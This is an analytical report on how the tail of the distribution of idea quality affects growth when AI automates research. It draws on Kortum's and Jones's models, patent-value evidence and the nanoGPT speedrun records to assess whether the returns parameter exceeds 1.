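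The lognormal produces accelerating growth even though its r falls as draws accumulate, because r falls too slowly to offset the faster growth in recipes. Adding 1% more ingredients increases the number of recipes by about 7% when there are ten ingredients and 14% when there are twenty. Over the same range, r falls from 0.30 to 0.20, so 1% more ingredients raises the frontier by about 2.1% at first and 2.8% later. Under the exponential, r falls exactly fast enough to offset the faster growth in recipes, and the gain stays at 1%.

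When the number of draws grows combinatorially, a normal distribution gives steady exponential growth in the best draw. If the logarithm of quality is normal instead, the logarithm of the best draw grows exponentially, so the growth rate of quality itself keeps rising. To get steady growth from a lognormal, ln K would have to increase with the square of time, which is faster than exponential growth in draws but slower than combinatorial growth.

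Jones proves that combinatorial growth in draws gives steady growth of the frontier only if the elasticity of the tail eventually rises as a power of quality, x. The exponential's elasticity rises in proportion to x and the normal's in proportion to x², so both meet this condition. The lognormal's rises only with ln x, which is slower than any power, and the Gompertz's rises faster than any power, so neither meets it. A Pareto tail has constant elasticity and would make growth explode.

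### Can anyone test that many recipes?

Forty ingredients make over a trillion recipes, too many for any research community to test individually. Jones replies that perhaps only the good ideas take time to evaluate. Cooks can dismiss chicken ice cream at once, and chess grandmasters often find the best move among a rapidly growing number of possible lines. His model also keeps the number of good ideas manageable. One new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, which produces about 0.7 records per product on average, however many recipes there were before. If each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year, each also has a fixed number of records to work on. The reply is plausible where people can recognise bad ideas easily, but much weaker where they need an expensive trial to identify them.

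The theorem also assumes that draws are independent, but recipes overlap heavily. Two recipes that share 19 of their 20 ingredients will often turn out much alike, so a million recipes may amount to far fewer than a million independent draws. Jones expects his results to hold if the correlation between recipes falls off quickly, but he leaves that extension to later work.

Thin tails also weaken the incentive to do research. Under the exponential distribution, the expected gap between the best idea and the second best stays constant as the frontier rises, so as a share of the frontier it falls from about 14% at a thousand draws to 7% at a million. If the owner of the best idea can charge only for its advantage over the next best, the reward for improving on it shrinks, and so does private research. Jones shows that a planner who chose the best level of research would still get steady growth,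 but he concludes that the model needs a different theory of what inventors can charge.

Some economists doubt that productivity has grown exponentially. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones (not the Charles Jones behind the theorem), Lopez-Salido and Philippon find that US productivity tends to rise by similar amounts over time, rather than by similar percentages. An exponential tail would produce that pattern from an exponentially growing number of draws, with no combinatorial explosion. Other models would too, and the finding concerns the whole economy, where research is only one source of productivity growth.

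Jones's alternative also changes what we can infer about the tail from a constant r. Forecasters measure research by counting people, money or computing power, because they cannot count draws. If each unit of effort produces a fixed number of draws, a constant r implies a Pareto tail. But if each unit of effort adds a fixed number of new ingredients, an exponential tail also gives a constant r, equal to 1. The number of records helps to distinguish the two explanations, because as research grows, records per researcher fall in the first case and hold steady in the second.

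## What happens under each tail when AI does the research?

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to the frontier. Suppose that each unit of effort produces a fixed number of draws and that λ is 1. Then:

draws per year = c × Z

where c is a constant. The research stock K grows at the rate cZ/K, and the frontier grows r times as fast:

growth rate of Z = r × c × Z/K

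Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, as in the standard growth equation. Here, the speedup happens because Z/K rises. When r is falling, the frontier's growth rate peaks a little before r reaches 1.

The table applies these equations to the earlier distributions. The calculation, which combines Jones's theorem with the feedback loop, is original to this report, as are later figures without a cited source. It assumes that humans have made 1,000 draws when AI takes over and that AI starts by making 1,000 a year. Growth rates are continuously compounded, so steady growth of 100% a year multiplies the frontier by about 2.7 each year.

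| Distribution | Frontier's growth rate at the start | Growth rate after ten years | Frontier after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto (a = 0.5) | 200% | Infinite after one year | – |
| Pareto (a = 0.9) | 111% | Infinite after nine years | – |
| Pareto (a = 1) | 100% | 100% | 22,000 |
| Lognormal (σ = 4) | 119% | 35% | About 4,000 |
| Pareto (a = 2) | 50% | 8% | 6 |
| Lognormal (σ = 1) | 30% | 3% | 2.2 |
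| Exponential | 14% | 1% | 1.4 |
| Uniform | 0.1% | Below 0.001% | 1.001 |

### Pareto tails

Under a Pareto tail, K is Z^a, so the frontier's growth rate is (c/a) × Z^(1 − a). If a is below 1, this rate rises with the frontier, and the frontier diverges in finite time. If its growth rate is now g, the time left is:

T = 1 / ((1 − a) × g)

If a is 0.5 and g is 200% a year, T is one year. The frontier reaches 4 times its starting level after six months, 16 times after nine months and 100 times after about eleven.

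If a is above 1, the growth rate falls from the start, although the frontier keeps rising without limit. When a is 2, for example, the frontier rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The loop produces steady exponential growth only when a is exactly 1.

These are typical paths, and luck matters a lot when the tail is this fat. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a random version of the loop in which improvements arrive one at a time and each multiplies the frontier by a random factor. They prove that the frontier is certain to diverge in finite time if r is above 1 and never does if r is 1 or less.

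One of their special cases matches a single Pareto pool exactly. In the example where a is 0.5, their formula gives an average of two years to divergence, with a 90% range from about four months to almost five years. About three-quarters of possible histories take longer than the typical path, which takes one year. Research doesn't speed up until the first record arrives, and there is a 37% chance that none arrives in the first year.

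Li and colleagues show that the frontier never becomes infinite if there is any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. But growth still accelerates. If r is 2, the logarithm of the frontier eventually doubles with every delay period, so with a three-month delay, it would double every three months.

### Thinner tails and ceilings

Under the lognormal, growth can accelerate and later slow down. Since r is roughly σ²/ln Z, it falls to 1 when ln Z is near σ². For large σ, a more exact calculation gives ln Z near σ² − 1 for this point and near σ² − 2 for the peak in the frontier's growth rate.

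With σ at 4, the frontier grows fastest after about 4,200 draws, nearly eight times as fast as after ten draws. After about 12,000 draws, r falls below 1. That number rises steeply with σ, from about 280 draws when σ is 3 to 1.3 million when σ is 5. AI research could therefore accelerate for a long time under a lognormal with a large σ. With σ at 1, growth is already slowing after the first few draws.

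The frontier's growth rate is c/K under the exponential distribution, so it halves each time the research stock doubles. Under the uniform distribution, it is about c/K². Growth never accelerates in either case.

However, a ceiling on idea quality doesn't always prevent a long acceleration. If we remove every idea above some maximum quality from a Pareto distribution with a = 0.5, r stays above 1 until the frontier reaches a quarter of that maximum, and the frontier's growth rate keeps rising until the frontier reaches a ninth of it. Progress would follow the S-shaped curve that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes as usual for finite systems, but the slowdown would come very late.

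Under other assumptions about a ceiling, the slowdown starts earlier. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) subtracts a fixed amount from r with each doubling of software, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r started at 2, it would fall to 1 after half the doublings. With 30 doublings to go, progress would slow over the last 15, compared with the last two for the truncated Pareto. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a more general "frontier hardness", which can change in any way as capability advances. A forecast of when acceleration ends depends heavily on which assumption it uses, and knowing r today is not enough to choose between them.

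### Lasting acceleration needs an infinite average

With a single Pareto pool, r can exceed 1 only if the tail exponent a is below 1, which means the distribution has an infinite mean. This is easy to miss because forecasters usually choose λ and β without mentioning a distribution.

The link between acceleration and an infinite mean is not peculiar to the Pareto. Write Z(K) for the typical frontier after K draws. The average quality of an idea is the area under the curve Z(K)/K², and the time the loop takes to add more draws is the area under 1/(c × Z(K)). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about such areas, then gives:

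time to go from K₀ to K draws ≥ (ln(K/K₀))² / (c × average quality)

If average idea quality is finite, the minimum time needed for the research stock to double a given number of times grows with the square of that number, so the minimum for a hundred doublings is a hundred times the minimum for ten. On the typical path, a finite average therefore rules out divergence and even lasting exponential growth, whatever the distribution's shape. Growth can still accelerate for a long time first, as it does under the lognormal.

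The infinite average implied by r above 1 only shows that acceleration must end at some point, which few people dispute. Nothing in a finite world has infinite quality, but the truncated Pareto has a finite average and behaves almost the same until the frontier is near its maximum. The size of each improvement is a better test of r above 1, because researchers could already have observed its consequences.

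### How large would the records be?

The median record multiplies the frontier by 2^(1/a), so when a is below 1, more than half of all records at least double the frontier, and more than one in ten raise it at least tenfold. When a is 0.5, one record in ten raises it at least a hundredfold.

For comparison, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold. The natural logarithm of 700 is about 6.6, and each record adds 1/a to the logarithm on average, so a gain of that size takes about 6.6 × a records. That is fewer than seven if a is below 1 and about three if a is 0.5.

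Luck doesn't change this much. For a given total gain, the number of records follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent random events. Even with a at 1, the chance of reaching 700-fold through 20 or more records is less than 1 in 50,000. So if dozens of separate improvements contributed to the gain, a single Pareto pool with r above 1 is not a credible description of how it happened. (This assumes that the supply of AI research labour rises in proportion to training efficiency. If it rises faster, r can exceed 1 with smaller steps in efficiency.)

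### Can r exceed 1 without enormous records?

It can, if software has many components that improve separately and their gains multiply. For example, better data might halve the computation that training needs, and a better training method might halve it again. Suppose there are n such components, each with its own frontier and a Pareto tail with exponent a, and researchers divide their draws equally among them. Each component's frontier rises as K^(1/a), and the product of all n rises as K^(n/a). Therefore:

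r = n/a

With ten components and a = 8, r is 1.25, and the feedback loop still diverges in finite time, even though the average idea has finite quality, the median record improves efficiency by only 9%, and a 700-fold gain takes about 52 records.

This works only if the gains multiply. Kortum also gave each good its own frontier, but he measured productivity as an average across goods. Averaging makes each record's effect small, because a large improvement to one good in a thousand hardly changes the average. But r remains 1/a, so r above 1 would still need a below 1. r also remains 1/a when each component uses part of a total computing bill, because halving the cost of every component only halves the total.

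Multiplying components also weakens the case for a constant r. If each component has an exponential tail, r is the number of components divided by the logarithm of the draws per component. With ten components, r is 1.45 after 1,000 draws per component and 0.72 after a million. The loop would therefore accelerate at first and then slow down, even though no component has a fat tail.

A second possibility is that research improves the distribution itself. Kortum suggested that successful research could create general knowledge that shifts the distribution of undiscovered techniques, but left this for later work. In *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (Chen, 2023), firms search for ideas and the Pareto exponent of their productivity falls over time towards 1. Jones is less convinced that shifts are necessary, arguing that one fixed distribution can cover all past and future technologies,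 with some ideas having to come before others, as semiconductors came before smartphones. If the distribution does improve, r can exceed 1 when a is above 1, because some of the frontier's growth comes from the improved distribution.

Third, new ideas may add to old ones instead of replacing them. Suppose software efficiency is the sum of the contributions from all ideas. If the average contribution is finite, the total is roughly proportional to the number of ideas, so r equals 1 whatever the tail, and the loop grows exponentially. As with the best draw, r can exceed 1 only if the average is infinite.

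Ideas that each add a percentage are far more powerful. If every draw added 1% on average, r would be 0.01 × K, which rises without limit, so the loop would diverge even if no single idea were outstanding. To prevent this, something else would have to make ideas harder to find. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements can follow any size distribution, and a separate exponent governs how often they arrive. Their loop therefore diverges for r above 1 whether each improvement is worth 5% or 100%. In a single pool, however, the same tail determines both how often records arrive and how large they are.

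The size of records is therefore strong evidence against one explanation of r above 1, but only weak evidence against r above 1 itself. If improvements are small and r is still high, the explanation has to involve multiplying components, a shifting distribution or cumulative percentage gains. r then stays constant only if those features also stay the same, and a Pareto tail alone no longer guarantees it.

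### Duplicated research and scarce experiments

So far, the loop has wasted no research and has always had enough computing power for experiments. If AI researchers duplicate some of each other's work, a frontier of Z produces draws in proportion to Z^λ, and the frontier accelerates only if a is below λ. Since β equals a in a single pool, this is the familiar condition that λ must exceed β. Trammell and Korinek (2023) also derive this condition for automated research across the whole economy in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

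The condition is stricter still because experiments need computing power as well as labour. Forethought combines the two in a formula with an exponent α on labour. If α is 0.5 and computing power is fixed, doubling the labour raises research input by only 41%. Duplication reduces the effect again, so draws are proportional to Z^(λα), and acceleration requires that a be less than λα. Forethought's median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α.

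| Research process | Acceleration needs a below | Median record multiplies the frontier by more than |
|---|---|---|
| No duplication, ample computing power | 1 | 2 |
| λ = 0.6, ample computing power | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 |

Forethought's median β is 0.25, which gives an r of 1.2. In a single Pareto pool, a would also be 0.25, and the median record would be worth as much as a sixteenfold increase in the number of AI researchers. Forethought estimated these values from broad trends and did not assume a single pool, so its work is consistent, but its median forecast relies on one of the other explanations. With ten multiplying components of equal weight, a would be 2.5 and the median record would be a 32% improvement.

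The formula with α also assumes that AI labour can partly substitute for experiments. If every draw instead needs an experiment using a fixed amount of computing power, AI can make only a constant number of draws a year, however good the software becomes. In the earlier example with a at 0.5, the frontier would grow 121-fold in ten years instead of diverging after one year, and its growth rate would fall from 200% to 18%. Growth slows for every Pareto tail under this constraint. The original loop returns only if better software proportionally reduces the computing power each experiment needs.

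Limits on parallel research, which cast doubt on a fixed λ, could also tighten the condition. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, attributes these limits to experiments that must wait for earlier results and to the difficulty of keeping a million AI researchers from repeating each other's plans. Better coordination tools could let more of them work usefully at once. If the number of useful draws per year cannot exceed a multiple of Z^q, with q below 1, the frontier can diverge only if a is below q. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how quickly such limits rise.

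AI could also make the condition easier to meet. Trammell and Korinek observe that extra resources for human research can only add more people, who communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can support larger and better-integrated AI systems. That could make λ higher for AI than for humans. If so, the loop could keep accelerating with thinner-tailed ideas than a λ estimated from human research teams would imply.

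## Do measured idea values have a Pareto tail?

Kortum inferred the Pareto tail from the steadiness of economic growth. Other support could come from a reason to expect such a tail or from measurements of how good or valuable ideas turn out to be.

### Techniques that cost almost nothing

An ordinary distribution of costs can produce a Pareto tail in efficiency. Suppose each draw is a way of doing some task, its cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its efficiency is 1 divided by its cost. An efficiency above 100 requires a cost below 0.01, which has a 1% chance. In general, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x, a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1. The lowest cost after K draws is about 1/K, so doubling the number of draws roughly doubles the best efficiency found. Any cost distribution with a smooth, positive density near zero gives the same exponent, because only that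 part of the distribution affects the tail.

More generally, if the chance of a cost below c is proportional to c^a when c is small, efficiency has a tail exponent of a. If the cost is the sum of three parts and each draw sets all three afresh, the total is low only when all three parts are low at once, so a is 3 and r is 1/3. If researchers can instead redraw one part at a time and keep the best version of each, r returns to 1. In a single pool, a smooth density at zero cost can raise r to 1, the threshold for accelerating growth, but not above it. For r to exceed 1, techniques would have to crowd together near zero cost, as they do if the chance of a cost below c is the square root of c, which makes a equal to 0.5.

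The economist John Muth used a search model to explain learning curves, in which costs fall by a similar percentage each time cumulative experience doubles. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives such curves from a similar process. In its model, each attempt, such as a grant application, has many components. For each component, people either reuse the best earlier version or create a new one with a score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and they replace good versions less often than bad ones. If the chance of replacing a component equals its distance from a perfect score, that distance halves, on average, each time the number of attempts quadruples. The uniform distribution gave the worst returns in the earlier tables because those tables used the score itself as quality. If quality is instead 1 divided by the distance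 from a perfect score, the same draws have a Pareto tail.

Yin and colleagues compared their model with 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health and with records of startups and terrorist attacks. Among people and groups who eventually succeeded, the time between failed attempts fell roughly as a power of the number of failures. This pattern matches the model and supports their account of learning, but it is only weak evidence about the tail because they assumed the distribution of scores.

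A positive minimum cost ends the tail. If we add 0.001 to every cost in the first example, no technique can have an efficiency above 1,000, and r is 0.99 after ten draws, 0.5 after a thousand and 0.01 after a hundred thousand. Training a language model always takes some computation, so its cost must have a positive minimum too. But as with the truncated Pareto tail, the slowdown comes late. In the example, r is still 0.9 when the best technique found so far costs ten times the minimum. So a nearly constant r in past data is compatible with a hard limit fairly close ahead.

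### Growth can create the same tail

Sales can also develop a Pareto tail after ideas are found, even if the ideas are equally good. Suppose that every new product starts with the same sales, that sales grow by 5% a year, and that 5% of products disappear at random each year. Only the products that survive longest reach very large sales. If new products arrive at a steady rate, the chance that a product's sales exceed x times the starting level is 1/x, which is a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.

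In his 2004 paper on production functions, Jones discusses a similar result for cities by the economist Xavier Gabaix. Gabaix assumed that all cities grow at a common exponential rate, plus random shocks, and showed that their sizes come to follow a Pareto distribution. This is roughly the reverse of Kortum's result. Gabaix's result requires a lower limit on city size or some similar condition, without which the shocks can produce a lognormal distribution instead.

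This makes the evidence partly circular. Sales, profits and citations build up over time, so growth can give them a Pareto tail even if the ideas' values had a thin tail when researchers drew them.

### Patents worth millions and patents worth nothing

Jones also reviews attempts to measure the tail. In 1997, Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel studied the value of German and American patents. A Pareto distribution accurately described patents worth more than $500,000 or 100,000 Deutsche Marks, but a lognormal seemed to fit better over the whole range. A 2003 study by Bertran used citations to value patents and found evidence of a Pareto distribution. Profits from new drugs in the early 1990s were also highly skewed. Other studies find Pareto distributions in publications per scientist or patents per inventor, but those counts measure people's productivity rather than the quality of each idea.

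The studies of patent values and scientific productivity typically find tail exponents between 0.5 and 1.5. If value were the right measure of the frontier and no research were duplicated, r would lie between 0.67 and 2, so the feedback loop could either slow down or accelerate. These exponents also conflict with the statistical studies of productivity that Kortum cited, which imply an exponent of at least 10.

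The two sets of estimates can both be right if small differences in quality lead to large differences in value. Suppose value rises with the tenth power of quality, so that an invention 7% better than another is worth about twice as much. A tail exponent of 1 for value then corresponds to a tail exponent of 10 for quality. Value could rise this steeply in a market where customers all buy the best product, but the patent studies do not establish that it does.

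Differences in market size further weaken the link between patent value and idea quality. Suppose customers spend a fixed amount on a good, and the owner of a new technique can charge just under the cost of the old one. A technique that halves the cost earns its owner about half of that spending, and one that cuts the cost a hundredfold earns about 99%. The second technique is fifty times as efficient as the first but only about twice as profitable. In such markets, when one patent is worth a thousand times as much as another, the difference comes mostly from a larger market or a longer life, so the tail of patent values is weak evidence about the tail of idea quality.

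### Why a lognormal can pass for a Pareto

Even if value measured quality perfectly, data on the most valuable patents would often fit either distribution. To fit a Pareto tail, researchers usually choose a threshold and estimate the exponent from the values above it. The estimate is 1 divided by the average logarithm of the ratio of each value to the threshold.

Suppose patent values are really lognormal, and the standard deviation of their logarithm is 2.5. The best patent in a thousand is then worth about 2,300 times as much as the median one. The table shows the results of fitting a Pareto tail to 10,000 such patents. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

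| Patents above the threshold | Number of patents | Fitted tail exponent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | 1.44 | 0.46 |

All three exponents fall in the range that Jones reports. The exponent rises with the threshold because the lognormal tail keeps getting thinner, whereas a true Pareto tail would give the same exponent at every threshold. The difference between the first two rows is large enough to detect. But someone could still argue that a Pareto tail starts only at the top 1%, and the ten patents in the last row are too few to settle the matter. With a sample of 1,000 patents, even the exponents in the first two rows would be hard to tell apart.

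Harhoff and colleagues' result, with a Pareto at the top and a lognormal overall, is therefore roughly what a lognormal alone would produce, but a true Pareto tail attached to a lognormal body would produce it too. The two possibilities lead to very different forecasts. With a Pareto exponent of 1.18, r stays at 0.85 however many draws are made, whereas under the lognormal it is 0.74 after a thousand draws, 0.51 after a million and 0.41 after a billion.

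### Small improvements and new kinds of product

Fitting one tail to all inventions also assumes that they come from the same distribution. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin, 2025) separates the inventions that firms built on the web and on smartphones into two kinds. Incremental inventions, such as an app for a radio station, add to an existing business at low cost and with little risk. Novel inventions create a new product or service. They cost more and usually fail, though some succeed, such as Snapchat's disappearing messages.

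The study covers 2,400 leading websites and apps in 2013. According to Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption*, a summary of the work, incremental inventions accounted for about 6% of the observed value. Even if every unobserved small firm had made only incremental inventions, the incremental share would be below 18%. Retail and four media and entertainment industries produced 97% of the value from novel inventions. Bresnahan and colleagues conclude that the value distributions of incremental and novel inventions are far apart.

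Their evidence from local radio also shows that an invention's value can reflect the size of the firm that adopts it more than the quality of the idea. Among more than 2,000 stations, those with more listeners in 1993 had larger online audiences in 2013, as the model predicts if every station made a similar small improvement. Newspapers fitted the model less well because, in a sample of about 100, the larger papers gained more than a proportionate share of online readers.

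A mixture of two kinds of idea can make r rise as research proceeds. Suppose 99% of draws have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 3, and 1% have a tail with an exponent of 1. At first most records come from the common kind, and r is about 0.34 after eight draws. But the rare kind has the fatter tail, so most records eventually come from it. After about 500 draws, a new record is equally likely to come from either kind, and by 10,000 draws r is about 0.98. Someone who estimated r from the early records would greatly underestimate its later value.

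This study doesn't show whether AI research works that way. It covers leading products, so it leaves out most of the failures, which a count of draws has to include. Novel projects also cost more. If one novel attempt costs as much as a hundred incremental ones, a firm that chooses it gives up a hundred draws from the incremental distribution.

### A contest to train a small model quickly

AI research has a public record of improvements measured by training time, which avoids some of the problems with patent values. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest described in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model until it predicts a fixed set of web text to a given accuracy. The target is the accuracy of a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes to train and counts as the first record. Anyone can submit faster code, with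 enough repeated runs to show that it reliably reaches the target.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports 77 records by early 2026, with the training time down to 1.4 minutes. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the later records, which bring the total to 93 and the time to 6.7 seconds. The first record is the starting point, so the other 92 have made training about 400 times as fast.

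| Records | Improvements | Training time at the end | Average gain in speed per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–17 (to December 2024) | 16 | 3.6 minutes | 17% |
| 18–91 (from January 2025) | 74 | 68 seconds | 1.6% |
| 92 | 1 | 40 seconds | 69% |
| 93 (October 2026) | 1 | 6.7 seconds | 495% |

The second row allows for changes in timing rules and software that added about five seconds.

A single fixed pool cannot explain this history. Under the 1/K rule, 77 records would take about e^76 draws, or 10^33, and all 93 would take about 10^40. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a related contest. If each run were a draw from one pool, those runs would produce about ten records.

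The sizes of the records also don't fit a single Pareto pool, in which percentage gains would have the same distribution throughout the contest. Under that model, given the average gain over all 92 improvements, the chance that any of them would be as large as the last one is less than one in a billion.

The count is just as hard to reconcile with the fat tail that an accelerating loop would need. If *a* is below 1, a 400-fold gain should take about six records or fewer.

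### What could replace the single pool?

Contestants start from the current record's code and change part of it. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 such changes, with estimated savings of about 28 seconds in total and at most about 4 seconds each. The changes included a new schedule for the amount of text processed at each step, a faster way to multiply certain matrices and the removal of one layer of the network.

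The earlier model, in which the gains from n separate components multiply, fits this better. The 76 improvements up to early 2026 raised speed by an average of 4.6% each, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 22. The next table shows how many draws would produce 76 improvements, treating the original code as one draw for each component. In the last column, r is n/a.

| Components | Draws needed for 76 improvements | Returns parameter (r) |
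|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^33 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 30 million | 0.23 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1,400 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 400 | 1.8 |

With ten or twenty components, the number of draws falls to a level that people and machines could plausibly have tried. But the same 76 improvements are compatible with values of r on both sides of 1. A count of all the ideas that contestants tried, including the failures, would narrow the range considerably, but the contest keeps only the successes.

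The multiplication is also an approximation. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, so reductions in the two multiply together, while the time saved by separate changes within the same step only adds. Some records also combine several changes, so there are fewer records than useful ideas.

Another possible replacement is local search, in which each trial is a small variation on the current best version. If a variation is equally likely to help no matter what researchers have already found, records arrive at a constant rate instead of becoming rarer. Cunningham and Shetty report that an agent Andrej Karpathy ran on a similar task kept about 20 of roughly 700 changes. The same number of draws from a single pool would give about seven records. They compare research to exploring a landscape and describe the random landscape in Kortum's model as degenerate. In that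 model, future progress depends only on a researcher's current height. In a more realistic landscape, two researchers at the same height can have different prospects, because one may be near the top of a small hill and the other at the foot of a large one. Under local search, r depends on how quickly helpful variations run out, which the tail of a fixed distribution doesn't determine.

### Borrowed improvements

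Some of the largest improvements came from research outside the contest. One contestant cut training time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, an existing software tool for the part of the model that relates words to one another. Upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, cut training time by 8%, and a package of known techniques cut it by 32%. Contestants needed few trials to find these improvements because other researchers had already done the searching.

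Counting only the contest's own effort would therefore overstate r, especially in 2024, when contestants were catching up with published research. It would also make the tail look too fat, because a large borrowed gain would look like one very lucky draw. Ideas have also spread from the contest to other developers. The Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came from work on the contest and cut training time by 21%. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

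Gains in the contest may not fully carry over to larger models. By October 18, 2024, contestants had made training three to four times as fast as the original. Jordan scaled up that day's version to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the contest's model. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning at a cost of $233. An earlier reproduction had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. Jordan expects that some of the contest's other methods won't work at larger scales.

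The October 2026 record is a sharper example of this problem. Brunborg noticed that the computers' ordinary processors were mostly idle while the H100 chips did the training. He used them to build a table of what usually follows each short sequence in 37 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints work well on text that repeats, such as standard phrases and famous quotations. With them, the model reaches the target accuracy much sooner, but nobody has shown that they would speed up training as much for a large model meant for other purposes.

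It also came from a resource that earlier contestants had not used, and no one could have predicted its size from their records. None of the 74 small improvements from January 2025 onwards cut the time by more than about 8%. A Pareto tail fitted to them would have an exponent of about 63, and would put the probability of the next record being this large below 1 in 10^48.

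## What can a new paradigm do to the distribution of ideas?

The October 2026 speedrun record used processors that earlier contestants had left idle, which opened up ideas their trials could not have reached. A paradigm is a shared basic approach, such as breeding canes from chosen parents, that determines which ideas researchers can draw and how good those ideas can be. The ideas available within a paradigm form its pool. A new paradigm can change the distribution in several ways, but only some have a lasting effect on the returns parameter r.

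Kortum's 1994 model assumes a fixed distribution, which rules out all such changes. He left out spillovers, in which one discovery makes later ones easier, to keep the model simple, not because he thought them unimportant. He warned that a model with spillovers would still have to match the trends in research, patents and productivity.

Evenson and Kislev's 1976 model already allowed the distribution to change. In it, applied research draws from a distribution, and basic research can raise that distribution's average, widen its spread or open a new distribution. Before breeders knew how to make sugarcane flower, they could choose only among rare natural crossings, and most plants yielded about the same. Learning to induce flowering greatly widened the spread of yields, and later, choosing the parent plants raised the average. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines widened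 the spread for rice by collecting 15,000 varieties.

### When every idea gets better

Suppose a new paradigm multiplies the quality of every idea by s, including the ideas that researchers have already found. Under a Pareto tail, the frontier becomes:

Z ≈ s × K^(1/a)

With a = 2 and 10,000 draws, the frontier is 100. If s is 2, it jumps to 200. After that, each doubling of the research stock still multiplies the frontier by 1.41, so r is still 0.5. r doesn't change for any other tail either, because multiplying every quality by the same number only changes the units.

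In the feedback loop, a frontier twice as high supplies twice as much research labour, so the jump also doubles the frontier's growth rate. But if a is above 1, the growth rate then starts falling again, so a single jump cannot make the loop keep accelerating.

Some paradigms improve only the ideas that researchers draw afterwards. Each new draw then exceeds a high quality x with probability s^a × x^(−a), so it is worth s^a old draws, or four if s and a are both 2. Eaton and Kortum (2024), in *Technology and the Global Economy*, summarise the state of technology as the number of ideas multiplied by their minimum quality to the power a. When a is 2, 10,000 ideas with a minimum quality of 2 are equivalent to 40,000 ideas with a minimum of 1. We therefore cannot tell from data on the best ideas whether researchers had better ideas to draw from or simply drew more of them.

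In this case the frontier still ends up twice as high as it would have been, but gradually. If the change comes after 10,000 draws, r measured against the whole research stock starts at 2, then falls to 0.8 after 10,000 more draws and to 0.54 after 90,000 more.

Ruling out bad ideas in advance has the same effect under a Pareto tail, even though no idea gets better, because the remaining ideas have the same tail exponent and a higher minimum. According to *Basic Research and Prosperity* (van Bochove, 2012), ruling out bad ideas is the main way science helps technology. For example, alchemists kept trying to make gold until chemists discovered laws that ruled out their methods.

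The same improvement in ideas raises the chance of a record much more under a thin tail than under a fat one. After a million draws from the exponential distribution, the frontier is 13.8. Doubling the quality of future ideas raises the chance that the next draw is a record from one in a million to one in a thousand. Under a Pareto tail with a = 2, the same doubling raises the chance only to four in a million.

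The contrast is even greater when basic research adds a fixed amount to every idea, as in Evenson and Kislev's main example. Adding 2.3 to every future draw makes a record ten times as likely under the exponential, but only about 0.5% more likely under the Pareto with the frontier at 1,000.

### When the count of draws starts again

If a new paradigm opens a pool of ideas with the same distribution as the old one, and those ideas have to beat the best idea already found, drawing from it is no different from drawing again from the old pool. The count of draws starts again if gains from the new pool multiply those already made, or if the new ideas are so much better that the old best no longer matters.

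Let M be the number of draws in the new pool. The frontier is now proportional to M^(1/a), but the research stock K also includes all earlier draws. Each new draw adds one to both counts, so the percentage increase in M is K/M times the percentage increase in K. Therefore:

apparent r = (1/a) × K/M

The table assumes that a is 2 in both pools, that researchers made 10,000 draws from the old one, and that the new gains multiply the old frontier of 100.

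| Draws in the new pool (M) | All draws (K) | Frontier | Apparent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,000 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 3,200 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 32,000 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 100,000 | 0.505 |

The value of r is 0.5 in every row when measured against draws in the new pool alone. A forecaster who measured r as 5.5 after a thousand draws, and assumed it was constant, would expect the next doubling of the research stock to multiply the frontier by 45, but the true factor would be 3.5.

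The faster research grows, the sooner this inflation fades. If the research stock doubles every year, K/M is 2 one year after the switch and 1.14 after three years. If the stock grows by 4% a year, K/M takes about 18 years to fall to 2.

When the tail is thin, r is also higher in a new pool than in a heavily searched one. With an exponential distribution, r is about 0.07 after a million draws from the old pool but 0.22 after the first hundred draws from a new one, and it then falls along the same path as before. Researchers therefore need new pools to keep r from falling when the tail is thin, but not when the distribution is Pareto.

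Evenson and Kislev also consider an economy with many pools. They call a technology exhausted when another trial in its pool is no longer worth the cost. Cheaper trials can make an exhausted pool worth searching again. In their steady state, basic research opens new pools as fast as applied research exhausts old ones.

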